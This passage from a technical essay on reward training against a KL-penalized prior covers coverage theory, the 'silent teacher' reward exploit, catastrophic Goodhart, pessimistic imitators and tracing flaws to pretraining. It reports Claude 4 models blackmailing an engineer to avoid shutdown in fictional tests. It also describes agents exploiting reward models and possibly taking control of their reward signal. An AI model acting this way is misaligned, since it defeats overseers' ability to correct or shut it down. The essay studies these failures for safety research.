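The result also complicates the claim that a trained model's solutions were already in the prior. The mixed responses averaged 6,200 tokens, so each contained about 250 substitutions. Even if the untrained model gave every substituted token a probability of 30%, the chance of it making all 250 choices would be about one in 10^131. The chance of it solving the problem is higher, because many other responses lead to the same answer. So although Yue and colleagues found a high average probability per token when they scored a trained model's responses with its base model, the base model might never write those responses.

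### The cost of finding a rare behavior

Coverage theory treats a missing behavior as a cost instead of a limit. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coverage coefficient:

C = the largest value of π*(y) / π0(y) over all prompts and responses

Here π* is the optimal policy under the KL penalty. C is roughly the number of responses a developer must draw from the prior before a good one appears. If the optimal policy always gives a solution that the prior gives once in 100,000 attempts, C is 100,000.

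They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that finds responses by sampling from the model needs a number of samples of at least the order of:

min(C, exp(R/β))

R is the maximum reward. At R = 1 and β = 0.04, the second term is 72 billion, so C is usually smaller. A more sophisticated algorithm cannot avoid this requirement in general, but a better prior can reduce it.

The number of responses that someone has to score can be much smaller than the number sampled. Common methods explore only by chance, so they may need about as many scores as samples. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that samples widely from the prior but needs scores for only a small, informative selection, whose size does not grow with C. Poor coverage then adds computing time but not scoring work, which matters when each score requires an expert or a slow experiment.

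The algorithm can also need less computation if it can explore one token at a time. In the earlier example of a nine-token response, where each token has a probability of one in ten, coverage is a billion for the whole response but only ten for each token. Foster and colleagues prove that token coverage can replace response coverage under additional assumptions. Their theorems apply to simplified models, similar to a language model in which only the last layer is trained, so they are more useful for explaining the computation required than for predicting how long a real run will take.

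### How much exposure is enough

Nobody knows exactly what data a commercial model was pretrained on. To control the pretraining data, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (a different Zhang and Yue from those cited earlier) trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025). They used 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that had the same underlying arithmetic but different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. An answer counted as correct only if every reasoning step was right, so lucky guesses didn't count.

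In one experiment, the pretraining data contained problems with 2 to 20 operations in setting A, but only two-operation problems in setting B. Reward training then used both settings. When setting B made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reward training failed to transfer the skill to it. At 1%, those simple examples were enough for the model to learn to solve even 20-operation problems in setting B. But 1% of this dataset is about 100 million tokens, so the threshold doesn't show how many examples a large model needs.

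In another experiment, pretraining covered problems with up to 10 operations. Reward training never raised pass@128 on problems in that range, which the model could already solve given many attempts. Reward training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42 points. This may explain why studies of reward training disagree, since the usual mathematics benchmarks are close to the pretraining data and leave little room for pass@k to rise.

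In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) asked whether a model that knows every step of a task can learn to combine them. Three small models learned two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end and adding 3 to the first digit. All three performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. After reward training, the two Qwen models still solved none. The third, Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters), succeeded on 48% of attempts.

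Gemma may have been different because it could already solve a few of the training problems before reward training. According to the training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 problems at least once in 64 attempts each. That could be as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts, or about one in 21,000. The initial test could not have reliably detected such a low rate, because 9,600 failures rule out only rates above about one in 3,200.

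Six solved problems could be enough here because all the problems needed the same skill, so learning from one success helped with the rest. The earlier calculation of 230 samples per problem is too pessimistic for tasks like this, though it is more realistic when each problem needs its own insight.

A few demonstrations made a large difference. Qu gave the models 100 or 300 worked examples of combined operations before reward training:

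| Model | Worked examples | Success before reward training | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6% | 45% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19% | 87% |

### Finding and filling a gap

Cai and colleagues used a similar remedy on real mathematics problems. They first sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find the problems the model rarely or never solved. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 of these problems, half rarely solved and half never solved, and the original model learned from these solutions before ordinary GRPO training. The researchers repeated the cycle three times.

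Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. The new models solved 226 of 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts, but failed to solve 38 that the base models had solved.

This shows that a developer can fill some gaps with very little outside text, though not that reward training alone filled them. The main comparison also does not separate the effect of the written solutions from the effect of choosing problems of suitable difficulty. Some starting scores were suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a capable reasoning model, solved only 15% of MATH500 on its first attempt, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish within a length limit or to use the expected format.

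To look for gaps before training, a developer should sample from the prior on the actual training prompts, using the same sampling settings as the training run. If a behavior never appears, the 3/n limit gives the highest rate it is likely to have, which the developer can compare with the number of samples the run will draw. If the missing behavior is necessary, Qu suggests giving the model the first steps of a known solution and measuring how often it completes the rest. A model that succeeds when given the first two steps probably needs help with those early decisions. If it fails even at single steps, it may need more basic training data.

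Tests of single steps can be wrong as well. Some of Qu's models failed almost every isolated test of the second operation but used it correctly inside longer solutions. The total probability of one reference solution is also a poor test. Wu and colleagues measured the ProRL base model's perplexity on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for AIME 2024 problems that the base model could solve. It was only 1.24, which means the text was very predictable for the model. Yet at that perplexity, a particular 1,000-token solution has a probability of about one in 10^93. Looking for the few tokens in the solution that are very unlikely under the prior is more useful, since training will rarely sample them.

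## Checking what the prior fails to rule out

When a prior assigns the wrong probabilities, reward training can steer the agent towards actions that the trusted person it imitates would never take. A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this, because it limits how far the agent diverges from the prior, not from the person.

### Close to the imitation but not to the person

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality. If two towns are each within ten miles of a third, they are within twenty miles of each other. Cohen and colleagues prove that KL divergence does not obey this rule. Suppose a trusted operator never reveals a password, and an imitation of the operator reveals it 0.5% of the time. The operator's divergence from the imitation is log(1/0.995), or about 0.005 nats. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it. But the agent's divergence from the operator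 is infinite, because the agent sometimes reveals the password and the operator never does.

Behavioral cloning reduces only the operator's divergence from the imitation, and a divergence of 0.005 nats would be an excellent fit. Reward training can still make the remaining error much worse. If the reward favors revealing the password, a divergence budget of 1 nat lets the agent reveal it 30% of the time.

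Some other measures are worse than KL. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same event. A cap of 10% on this distance would let an agent reveal the password 10% of the time even if the prior were the actual operator. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under such a cap, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the reward.

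### Why a careful imitator leaves room for simple behavior

Their main theorem is about an ideal imitator that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the demonstrator. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2^(−n), so shorter programs start with more weight. The imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule and predicts the next action with a weighted average of the programs' predictions.

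Any program that describes the demonstrator well can be altered by adding an instruction to start maximizing reward when some event E first happens. If the instruction takes Δ bits, the altered program starts with 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Both programs make the same predictions until E happens, so earlier data cannot favor the original. When E happens, the imitator still assigns at least about 2^(−Δ) of its weight to the hypothesis that the demonstrator will now maximize reward. For a 20-bit instruction, that is about one in a million.

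An agent that maximizes reward from then on has a total divergence from the imitator of at most Δ · log 2 nats, or about 14 nats for 20 bits, however long it continues. (The paper divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which makes its bound looser.) The total stays small because the imitator treats the agent's actions as new evidence about the demonstrator. Suppose the maximizing hypothesis has a weight of one in a million, and every other hypothesis gives each of the agent's actions a probability of 1%:

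| Action | Weight on "maximizes reward" beforehand | Imitator's probability for the action | Divergence added (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.0001% | 1% | 4.6 |
| 2nd | 0.01% | 1% | 4.6 |
| 3rd | 1% | 2% | 3.9 |
| 4th | 50% | 51% | 0.7 |
| 5th | 99% | 99% | 0.01 |

After five actions the agent has used 13.8 nats, and all later actions together add almost nothing.

More training data hardly helps, because it affects the bound only by including more of the simple events, so that the next new one takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The trillionth time step, for example, is far away but takes very few symbols to describe. An agent can imitate the prior until such an event and save its whole budget for what follows.

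The theorem is about an ideal imitator that cannot be computed, and a neural network may leave more or less room for odd behavior. Δ also has to be small. The part of Δ that describes the goal plausibly is, since the agent observes its rewards and the program only has to add them up. But Δ also includes the length of a number that sets how much reward to aim for, which Cohen and colleagues say is harder to judge. The theorem proves only that a high-reward policy exists within the budget, not that training will find it. Such a policy is dangerous only if getting near-maximal reward is harmful, for example because the agent can get it by taking control of its own reward signal.

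### The silent teacher

The silent teacher described earlier comes from Cohen and colleagues' test of this argument. Mixtral, an open language model, was the prior for the teacher and also wrote the student's replies. A small model scored the sentiment of each reply from 0 to 1, and an empty reply scored 0.5. Episodes lasted 256 tokens, so shorter turns allowed more replies and more reward.

The researchers first tried a constant penalty per token. When the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned. They then changed the policy network to enforce a hard cap on the episode's total divergence.

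The researchers trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. Besides falling silent, the 20-nat agents switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. The 10-nat agents' budget was too small for all these changes, but they used nearly all of it to move towards empty replies, with moderate success.

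GPT-3.5 Turbo then judged pairs of transcripts. It chose the untrained Mixtral teacher over the 20-nat agents in 89% of comparisons and over the 10-nat agents in 85%. It chose the 10-nat agents over the 20-nat agents in 82%. The margins of error are about 4 points, which is what roughly 300 independent comparisons would give, so they don't seem to account for differences between training runs. The percentages are rough because there were only three agents per budget, one task and no human judges. The discarded run shows that agents don't always learn the exploit.

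Cohen and colleagues say they did not test their claim that policies with near-maximal reward are simple, which is one step of their argument. Silence probably maximizes the reward in this experiment, but it would be simple under any reward. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim, that simple behavior is easy to reach from a language model and reward training can exploit this.

It is also unclear how inaccurate Mixtral's probability was. Nobody counted silent teachers in its training data, and internet text includes blank worksheets and unfinished scripts, so the probability may partly reflect that data. Either way, a developer who wants the agent to act like a good teacher has the same problem.

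### Adding up the divergence over an episode

Training logs often contain the average divergence per token, which can hide a switch like the teacher's. A budget of 20 nats averages 0.08 nats per token over 256 tokens and 0.04 over 512. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the episode length without changing the total budget, the 10-nat agents gave empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often. Halving the average divergence did not make the agents more like the prior, because the divergence needed for the switch occurred at the start, and the agents then had more tokens in which to benefit from it.

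An auditor should add up the agent's divergence from the prior over whole episodes and plot it by position. A short spike followed by a long stretch near zero suggests that the agent has switched to a behavior that the prior is likely to continue once it has started. Before training, the auditor can test for this by writing the first few steps of a suspect behavior, such as three empty replies in a row, and measuring how likely the prior is to continue it. If the probability is close to 1, only the first steps use much of the divergence budget.

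In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter suggested also checking whether a high-level summary of each output looks normal. The divergence between summaries cannot exceed the divergence between the full texts, so measuring it against the same prior would not reveal any divergence that the full-text measurement missed. The check could help if people, or a model with better information about them, judged the summaries.

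### When a tiny divergence permits a huge reward

The theorem about simple behavior matters only if the agent's budget is at least several nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a case in which even a budget close to zero fails. The paper writes the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on whether U is heavy-tailed under the prior, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

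Suppose an agent changes only a fraction 10/t of its responses, so that they earn a reward above t. This adds about 10 points or more to the average reward, whatever t is. The table gives the divergence for a heavy tail, where the prior exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and a light one, where the probability is exp(−t):

| Reward threshold t | Share of responses changed | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
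|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the agent can make the divergence arbitrarily small by choosing rarer and more extreme responses. In the second row, even a penalty weight β of 1,000 would subtract only 2.4 points from a gain of at least 10. If the extreme scores come from errors, the true value hardly changes, because 9,999 responses in 10,000 are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

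When rewards are light-tailed, a small divergence permits only a small gain in reward. If the errors are also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. But independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the reward model makes large errors only on mediocre responses, with true values between −1 and 1. Selecting for ever higher rewards then picks mediocre responses with large errors, even if the errors average zero. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why overoptimization also occurs with light-tailed rewards.

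Researchers tested two open reward models for heavy tails by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores mostly followed something close to a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence they found in 1% of responses would add 13 nats of divergence but only about 0.02 points of reward. This is fairly good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, though no search can cover every text. Bounded rewards, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, rule out unlimited gains. Clipping an unbounded reward does the same, but it can cause new errors where extreme outcomes matter, as in stock trading.

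In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a different penalty, the Rényi divergence. At order 2, it is the logarithm of the average ratio π/π0 over the agent's own responses, so a huge ratio on a few responses makes the penalty large. In the heavy-tailed column above, it would be 12, 16 and 21 nats, increasing as KL decreases.

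The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a learned reward and made the reward's tails heavier by raising scores to the sixth power or higher. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while under Rényi penalties it mostly rose and leveled off. They found the same pattern when they trained a model to attack a reward model with meaningless token sequences. But they used β = 1 throughout, and Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty. They too say that ordinary open reward models look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts.

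### Imitators and agents that ask for help

Cohen and colleagues recommend a prior that gives no action more probability than the trusted person would. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had already designed one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps every model of the demonstrator that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With the remaining probability, it queries the demonstrator for help.

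Suppose two plausible models describe an operator in an unfamiliar situation:

| | Reply | Escalate | Reveal password | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Model 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% | – |
| Ordinary average | 75% | 20% | 5% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 60% | 10% | 0% | 30% |

If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. The agent's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so a limit on the first also limits the second. This argument doesn't need the triangle inequality, which KL divergence doesn't satisfy.

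The guarantee about asking for help still allows many requests. It makes the sum over time of the cubed probability of asking finite, so requests eventually become rare. For example, a request probability of t^(−0.34) at step t would satisfy this condition but produce about 14,000 requests in the first million steps.

Nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest approximating it with an ensemble, but are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, since it might omit the model that matters. Small disagreements between models would also add up over the tokens of a reply. If the lowest probabilities summed to 99% at each token, the imitator would finish a 256-token reply without asking for help only 8% of the time. Taking the lowest probability also removes rare good actions, so this remedy worsens the problem of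 missing behavior.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make the agent cautious through its expectations about reward instead of through the prior. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers rewards as low as −L possible. After long experience of good rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if L is large enough, the agent will never be the first to cause a given simple event. They also prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor at almost all times.

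The required L doubles with each extra bit needed to describe the event, and the paper's upper limit on how often the mentor must step in for safety grows in proportion to L. Protection against complicated disasters could therefore require a lot of supervision. The method also blocks harmless novelty and does not stop the agent from building a successor without the same restraint. It is uncomputable, and the paper has no experiments.

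A more practical option is to fine-tune the reward model so that it doesn't overrate unfamiliar responses. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does this and reports that policies trained on the resulting reward did better without a KL penalty than with one, while policies trained on the ordinary reward needed the penalty. This avoids relying on the prior to rule out bad responses, but only where the fine-tuning has lowered their scores.

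### Penalizing the states an agent reaches

Even with an accurate prior, small changes to each action can add up to a very different outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulated insulin controller whose reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained policy gives only slightly less insulin than the prior at each step, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore penalizes differences between the policy and the prior in occupancy measure, which is the share of time a policy spends in each state or state-action pair.

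Their penalty uses the χ² divergence, the average under the agent of the ratio between its occupancy and the prior's, minus 1. Let r be the correlation between the flawed reward and the true one in the situations the prior visits. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the prior, they prove that:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (gain in flawed reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

If r is 0.8 and the flawed reward improves by one standard deviation, the true reward must also improve as long as χ² is below 2.8. The χ² penalty also restrains rare events much more than KL does. A χ² of 1 limits the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 0.1%, while a KL of 1 nat allows it to reach nearly 10%.

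The table shows median true rewards over five training runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Task | Prior | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
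| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The gain is largest in glucose control, where penalizing actions did no better than keeping the prior. But Laidlaw and colleagues chose each method's penalty weight using the true reward, which a developer would not know. In pandemic policy, the agent also performed far worse than one trained on the true reward.

Nobody can compute these occupancies exactly in a large task, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the situations the agent reaches from those the prior reaches. This network needs only samples, so a developer could in principle compare the agent directly with recordings of the trusted people, without training a prior to imitate them. The network would still have to extrapolate to situations that the recordings don't cover.

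For a chatbot that gives a single reply, penalizing occupancy is the same as penalizing the response. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test language agents that use tools or hold long conversations, but they expect the two penalties to differ for them, because such an agent can reach an unusual situation through a series of ordinary-looking steps.

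## Finding where a flaw came from and correcting it

Developers usually notice a flaw after the agent is finished, when it could have come from the prior, the reward, the penalty weight or a combination of them. Five measurements help separate these causes in robots, offline agents and language models.

### Count the flaw before training

The first step is to count how often the prior shows the flaw, using the same prompts or starting states and sampling settings as for the trained agent. Labelers should not know which model produced each sample. Detecting small differences takes many samples. For example, telling a rate of 12% from one of 15% with 80% reliability takes about 2,000 samples from each model.

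Counting the flaw in the prior's training data as well as in its output helps show whether the flaw came from the data or from fitting the model. For a robot, this means comparing the recorded motions with skills sampled from the prior and decoded. For an offline agent, it means comparing the logged actions with the clone's, and for a language model, comparing the example responses with the reference model's. If 5% of the recordings contain a jerky grasp but 20% of the decoded skills do, most of the flaw comes from fitting the model, and cleaning the recordings will do little.

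### Compare the rewards of flawed and sound samples

The next step is to score the samples with the reward that training will maximize, which for an offline agent is the value estimate rather than the logged reward. Shapira and colleagues subtract each prompt's average score before comparing, so that differences between prompts don't distort the result. The comparison should also cover the top scores, which matter most when the penalty is weak. A flaw that appears in 8% of all samples but 30% of the top-scoring 1% is a warning sign.

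If flawed samples score higher, it is worth checking whether the labelers preferred them, using only pairs that set a flawed response against a sound one. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the Bradley-Terry formula fits the labelers and data are unlimited, flawed responses earn the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of labelers choosing them is positive. Counting wins can give a different answer. For example, if labelers choose the flawed response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, it wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so its average reward is slightly lower.

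If the labelers favored the sound responses but the reward model does not, the fault is in the reward model or its base. If the labelers favored the flawed ones, the developer may need to change their instructions or how they are selected. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the prompt's mistake. They did not test this, but a developer who knows who wrote each prompt and who judged the answers could.

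An outside auditor may have the prior and the trained model but not the reward model. The auditor can still recover the reward, up to a constant, from the formula for the optimum, as β · log(π(y)/π0(y)). In practice, the largest ratios often belong to junk tokens that neither model would write. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply each token's log-ratio by the average of its probabilities under the two models. They tested this weighted score on a small Gemma model fine-tuned to favor ten words about authority, and it identified those words better than any alternative they tried. The score measures what training changed, which may differ from what the reward favored if training stopped early.

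### Plot the flaw against divergence

The next step is to train the agent at four or five penalty weights, each about a third of the one before, and plot the flaw's rate against the divergence from the original prior. Checkpoints saved during each run add points to the plot, but they show the path of training rather than the optimum.

If the reward ignores an inherited flaw, the flaw's rate stays roughly flat during fine-tuning. If the reward amplifies the flaw, the rate starts at the prior's level and climbs. If the reward created the flaw, the rate stays near zero until the policy has moved far enough from the prior to reach it, then rises steeply.

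Testing a single penalty weight is not enough to tell whether the reward affects a flaw. In the earlier three-action example, flaw C is back at its original 8% when β is about 0.13, so a developer who tested only that value would wrongly conclude that the reward had no effect on it.

### Swap the prior, then the reward

The most direct test is to train with a different prior and the same reward, then with a different reward and the same prior. These invented flaw rates show how to read the results:

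| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior 1 | 30% | 26% |
| Prior 2 | 12% | 8% |

Changing the prior lowers the flaw's rate by 18 points under either reward, while changing the reward lowers it by 4 points with either prior. If the priors had rates of 28% and 10% before fine-tuning, reward 1 slightly increased the rate and reward 2 slightly reduced it, but most of the flaw was inherited.

The swap explains only differences between the versions tested. The 8% that remains in the best combination might come from data that both priors share, or from the same error in both rewards.

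Effects rarely add up this neatly when a reward strongly amplifies a flaw, because at the optimum the reward multiplies the odds of the flaw instead of adding points to its rate. Suppose two other invented priors have flaw rates of 20% and 2%, and a reward multiplies the odds by five. The trained rates are then 56% and 9%. Switching from the first prior to the second lowers the flaw rate by 46 points under this reward, but by only 18 under a neutral one. Comparing odds avoids this problem, because the reward multiplies both priors' odds by the same factor.

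Random variation can hide a small effect. Suppose runs that differ only in their random seed have a standard deviation of 3 points. With one run per combination, the reward's effect of 4 points has a margin of error of about 6 points. Three runs per combination reduce the margin to about 3.4 points.

The runs should also have the same divergence, not the same β, because a reward whose scores are more spread out acts like a smaller β. A language model's developer should change the starting model along with the reference. A robot's developer can fit priors to recordings of different operators, and a developer training offline can clone different parts of the log.

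Swapping the reward requires similar care because a reward model can keep values from its base model. A developer who changes only the comparisons used to train it may underestimate how much the reward contributes to the flaw.

### Test outside the prior's data

Finally, the count is worth repeating in situations that the prior's data do not cover. A robot's developer can put the kettle where no operator put it. A developer training offline on hospital records can leave one hospital's records out when fitting the prior, then compare the prior's choices with those records. A language model's developer can put a familiar request in an unfamiliar form, such as a task with tools instead of a chat.

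The developer should also record how confident the prior is. If a flaw appears only in unfamiliar situations and the prior is confident there, that suggests false certainty. If the prior spreads its probability widely and the agent settles on something no demonstrator would do, the likely cause is misplaced probability.

The table gives the usual patterns for flaws that the prior and reward produce in familiar situations:

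| Measurement | Inherited | Amplified | Made by the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate in the prior | Substantial | Above zero | Near zero |
| Reward of flawed samples | Similar to sound ones | Higher, on average or at the top | Much higher |
| Rate as divergence grows | Flat | Rises from the prior's rate, may fall later | Near zero, then a steep rise |
| Effect of a new prior | Large | Large, especially under the worse reward | Small |
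| Effect of a new reward | Small | Large, especially with the worse prior | Large |

A flaw may also spread as a side effect, because training a network on one behavior changes others. In that case, the flaw becomes more common even though flawed samples earn no extra reward.

### Swaps on real language models

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran a swap much like the invented one, but with instruction data in place of rewards. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three random seeds per combination. They then tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model how much to allocate to some purpose, with and without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%.

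Models with the same pretrained base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how much better items fit their own group than the other one. It was 0.10 when the researchers grouped models by base, 0.03 when they grouped them by instruction data, and 0.01 for random groups. Even a score of 0.10 means that the groups overlapped heavily.

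The study also shows why measuring a flaw in the prior is not enough to find where it came from. One test measured whether a conclusion's believability affects a model's judgment of valid arguments. Before instruction tuning, T5 and OLMo both scored close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1. Afterwards, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction datasets, most T5 models still had positive scores and most OLMo models negative ones. The pretrained models evidently differed in ways that the test before tuning did not detect, so a developer who compared only the scores from before the swap would have wrongly blamed the instruction data.

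OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the swap does not isolate the effect of the pretraining text. The researchers trained only small sets of added parameters, which may have increased the base model's influence on the results. However, they found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had fully fine-tuned.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, came closer to swapping rewards. They started from instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models and used two feedback datasets. UltraFeedback emphasizes following instructions and truthfulness, while HH-RLHF emphasizes helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained each pairing of model and dataset with both PPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

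The models then chose what a speaker would say about something like a friend's bad cake. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to have the right motives. Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama did, whichever dataset and method the researchers used. Training on UltraFeedback increased that weight in both models, and training on HH-RLHF increased the weight on kindness. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the two models did not converge.

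One measure, how far a speaker wants to seem informative instead of kind on a scale from 0 to 1, behaved differently. Under PPO, all four combinations ended near 0.7, while under DPO, Qwen approached 1 and Llama stayed lower. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, so the shared reward may have outweighed the difference between base models. Only the DPO runs tested a change of reward, and they did so indirectly, by changing the preferences.

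Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) changed the prior by training models on documents about their intended values before alignment fine-tuning. Models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on those documents. The effect of demonstrations therefore depends partly on what the model learned beforehand.

### Correcting the pretraining text

When a swap suggests that a flaw came from the prior, developers can change the language model's training text. An early experiment, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), kept the bad text but labeled it. The researchers used a classifier to score each sentence for toxicity, then put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned from both kinds of text, and at test time the researchers prompted it with the "good" marker.

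Both models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The ordinary model had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, and the model with markers scored 0.0011. This was a larger reduction than the researchers got by pretraining normally and then fine-tuning with the same method. They used the same classifier to label the text and to judge the result, so the experiment doesn't show what happened to offensive text that the classifier misses.

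Removing text altogether is better suited to dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after filtering out text related to biological weapons. A list of keywords flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents. The strictest version removed everything flagged. Another used a small classifier to review flagged documents in the last stage of training and keep the harmless biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

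The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the removed material, while a few hundred steps or fewer can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and no defense in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such information. Filtering deliberately creates a missing behavior, and it works for facts that a model can't easily rediscover. There is less reason to expect it to work for habits like flattery, which training with a reward can build from ordinary text.

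### Pretraining on text about AI

Language models also learn from text how AI systems are supposed to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in text about AI. For two of them, synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations made up about 1% of the training text. The researchers then asked each model to choose between a safe and a harmful action. They had written documents to match one set of questions, drawn from articles, and none to match a second set, drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action:

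| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text. The improvement on the textbook questions is the stronger evidence, because the models had not seen documents about those scenarios. The harmful examples had no effect on the textbook results.

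All four models then went through the same fine-tuning, so only their priors differed. When a prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model with good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time and the unchanged model 34%. Surprisingly, the model with harmful examples also did better than the unchanged one. Tice and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can target a flaw more easily when the model has learned it clearly. If so, a flaw that is more common in the prior is not always more common in the finished model.

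A developer doesn't need to repeat pretraining to get most of the benefit. Without the special prompt, the fine-tuned model chose the harmful action 13% of the time if it was pretrained with good examples throughout, and 15% if they appeared only in an extra billion tokens at the end. Average scores on seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 points, but accuracy on one test of physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55% in the model trained on the examples throughout.

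These were single runs with forced choices between two answers, and the fine-tuning did not include reinforcement learning. The correction also failed one test of generalization. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of unsafe data can make it misbehave much more widely, and pretraining on good examples did not prevent this.

### Tracing a flaw in Claude

In fictional workplace scenarios, Anthropic's commercial Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes in *Teaching Claude Why*. The training for good conduct might have accidentally encouraged blackmail, training on other tasks might have caused it as a side effect, or safety training might not have covered such situations, so the models fell back on habits from pretraining. Almost all of the safety training had used ordinary chats without tools,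 unlike the scenarios.

They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI was not named Claude, which suggests that the training was tied to the Claude character. Adding 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misbehavior, even though the stories did not target these scenarios and the later fine-tuning stayed the same.

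Misbehavior also fell during reinforcement learning, even in models that had not been given special documents. This is evidence against a faulty reward as the cause. But those runs used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so they could not show whether rewards for coding or other tasks had contributed to the flaw.

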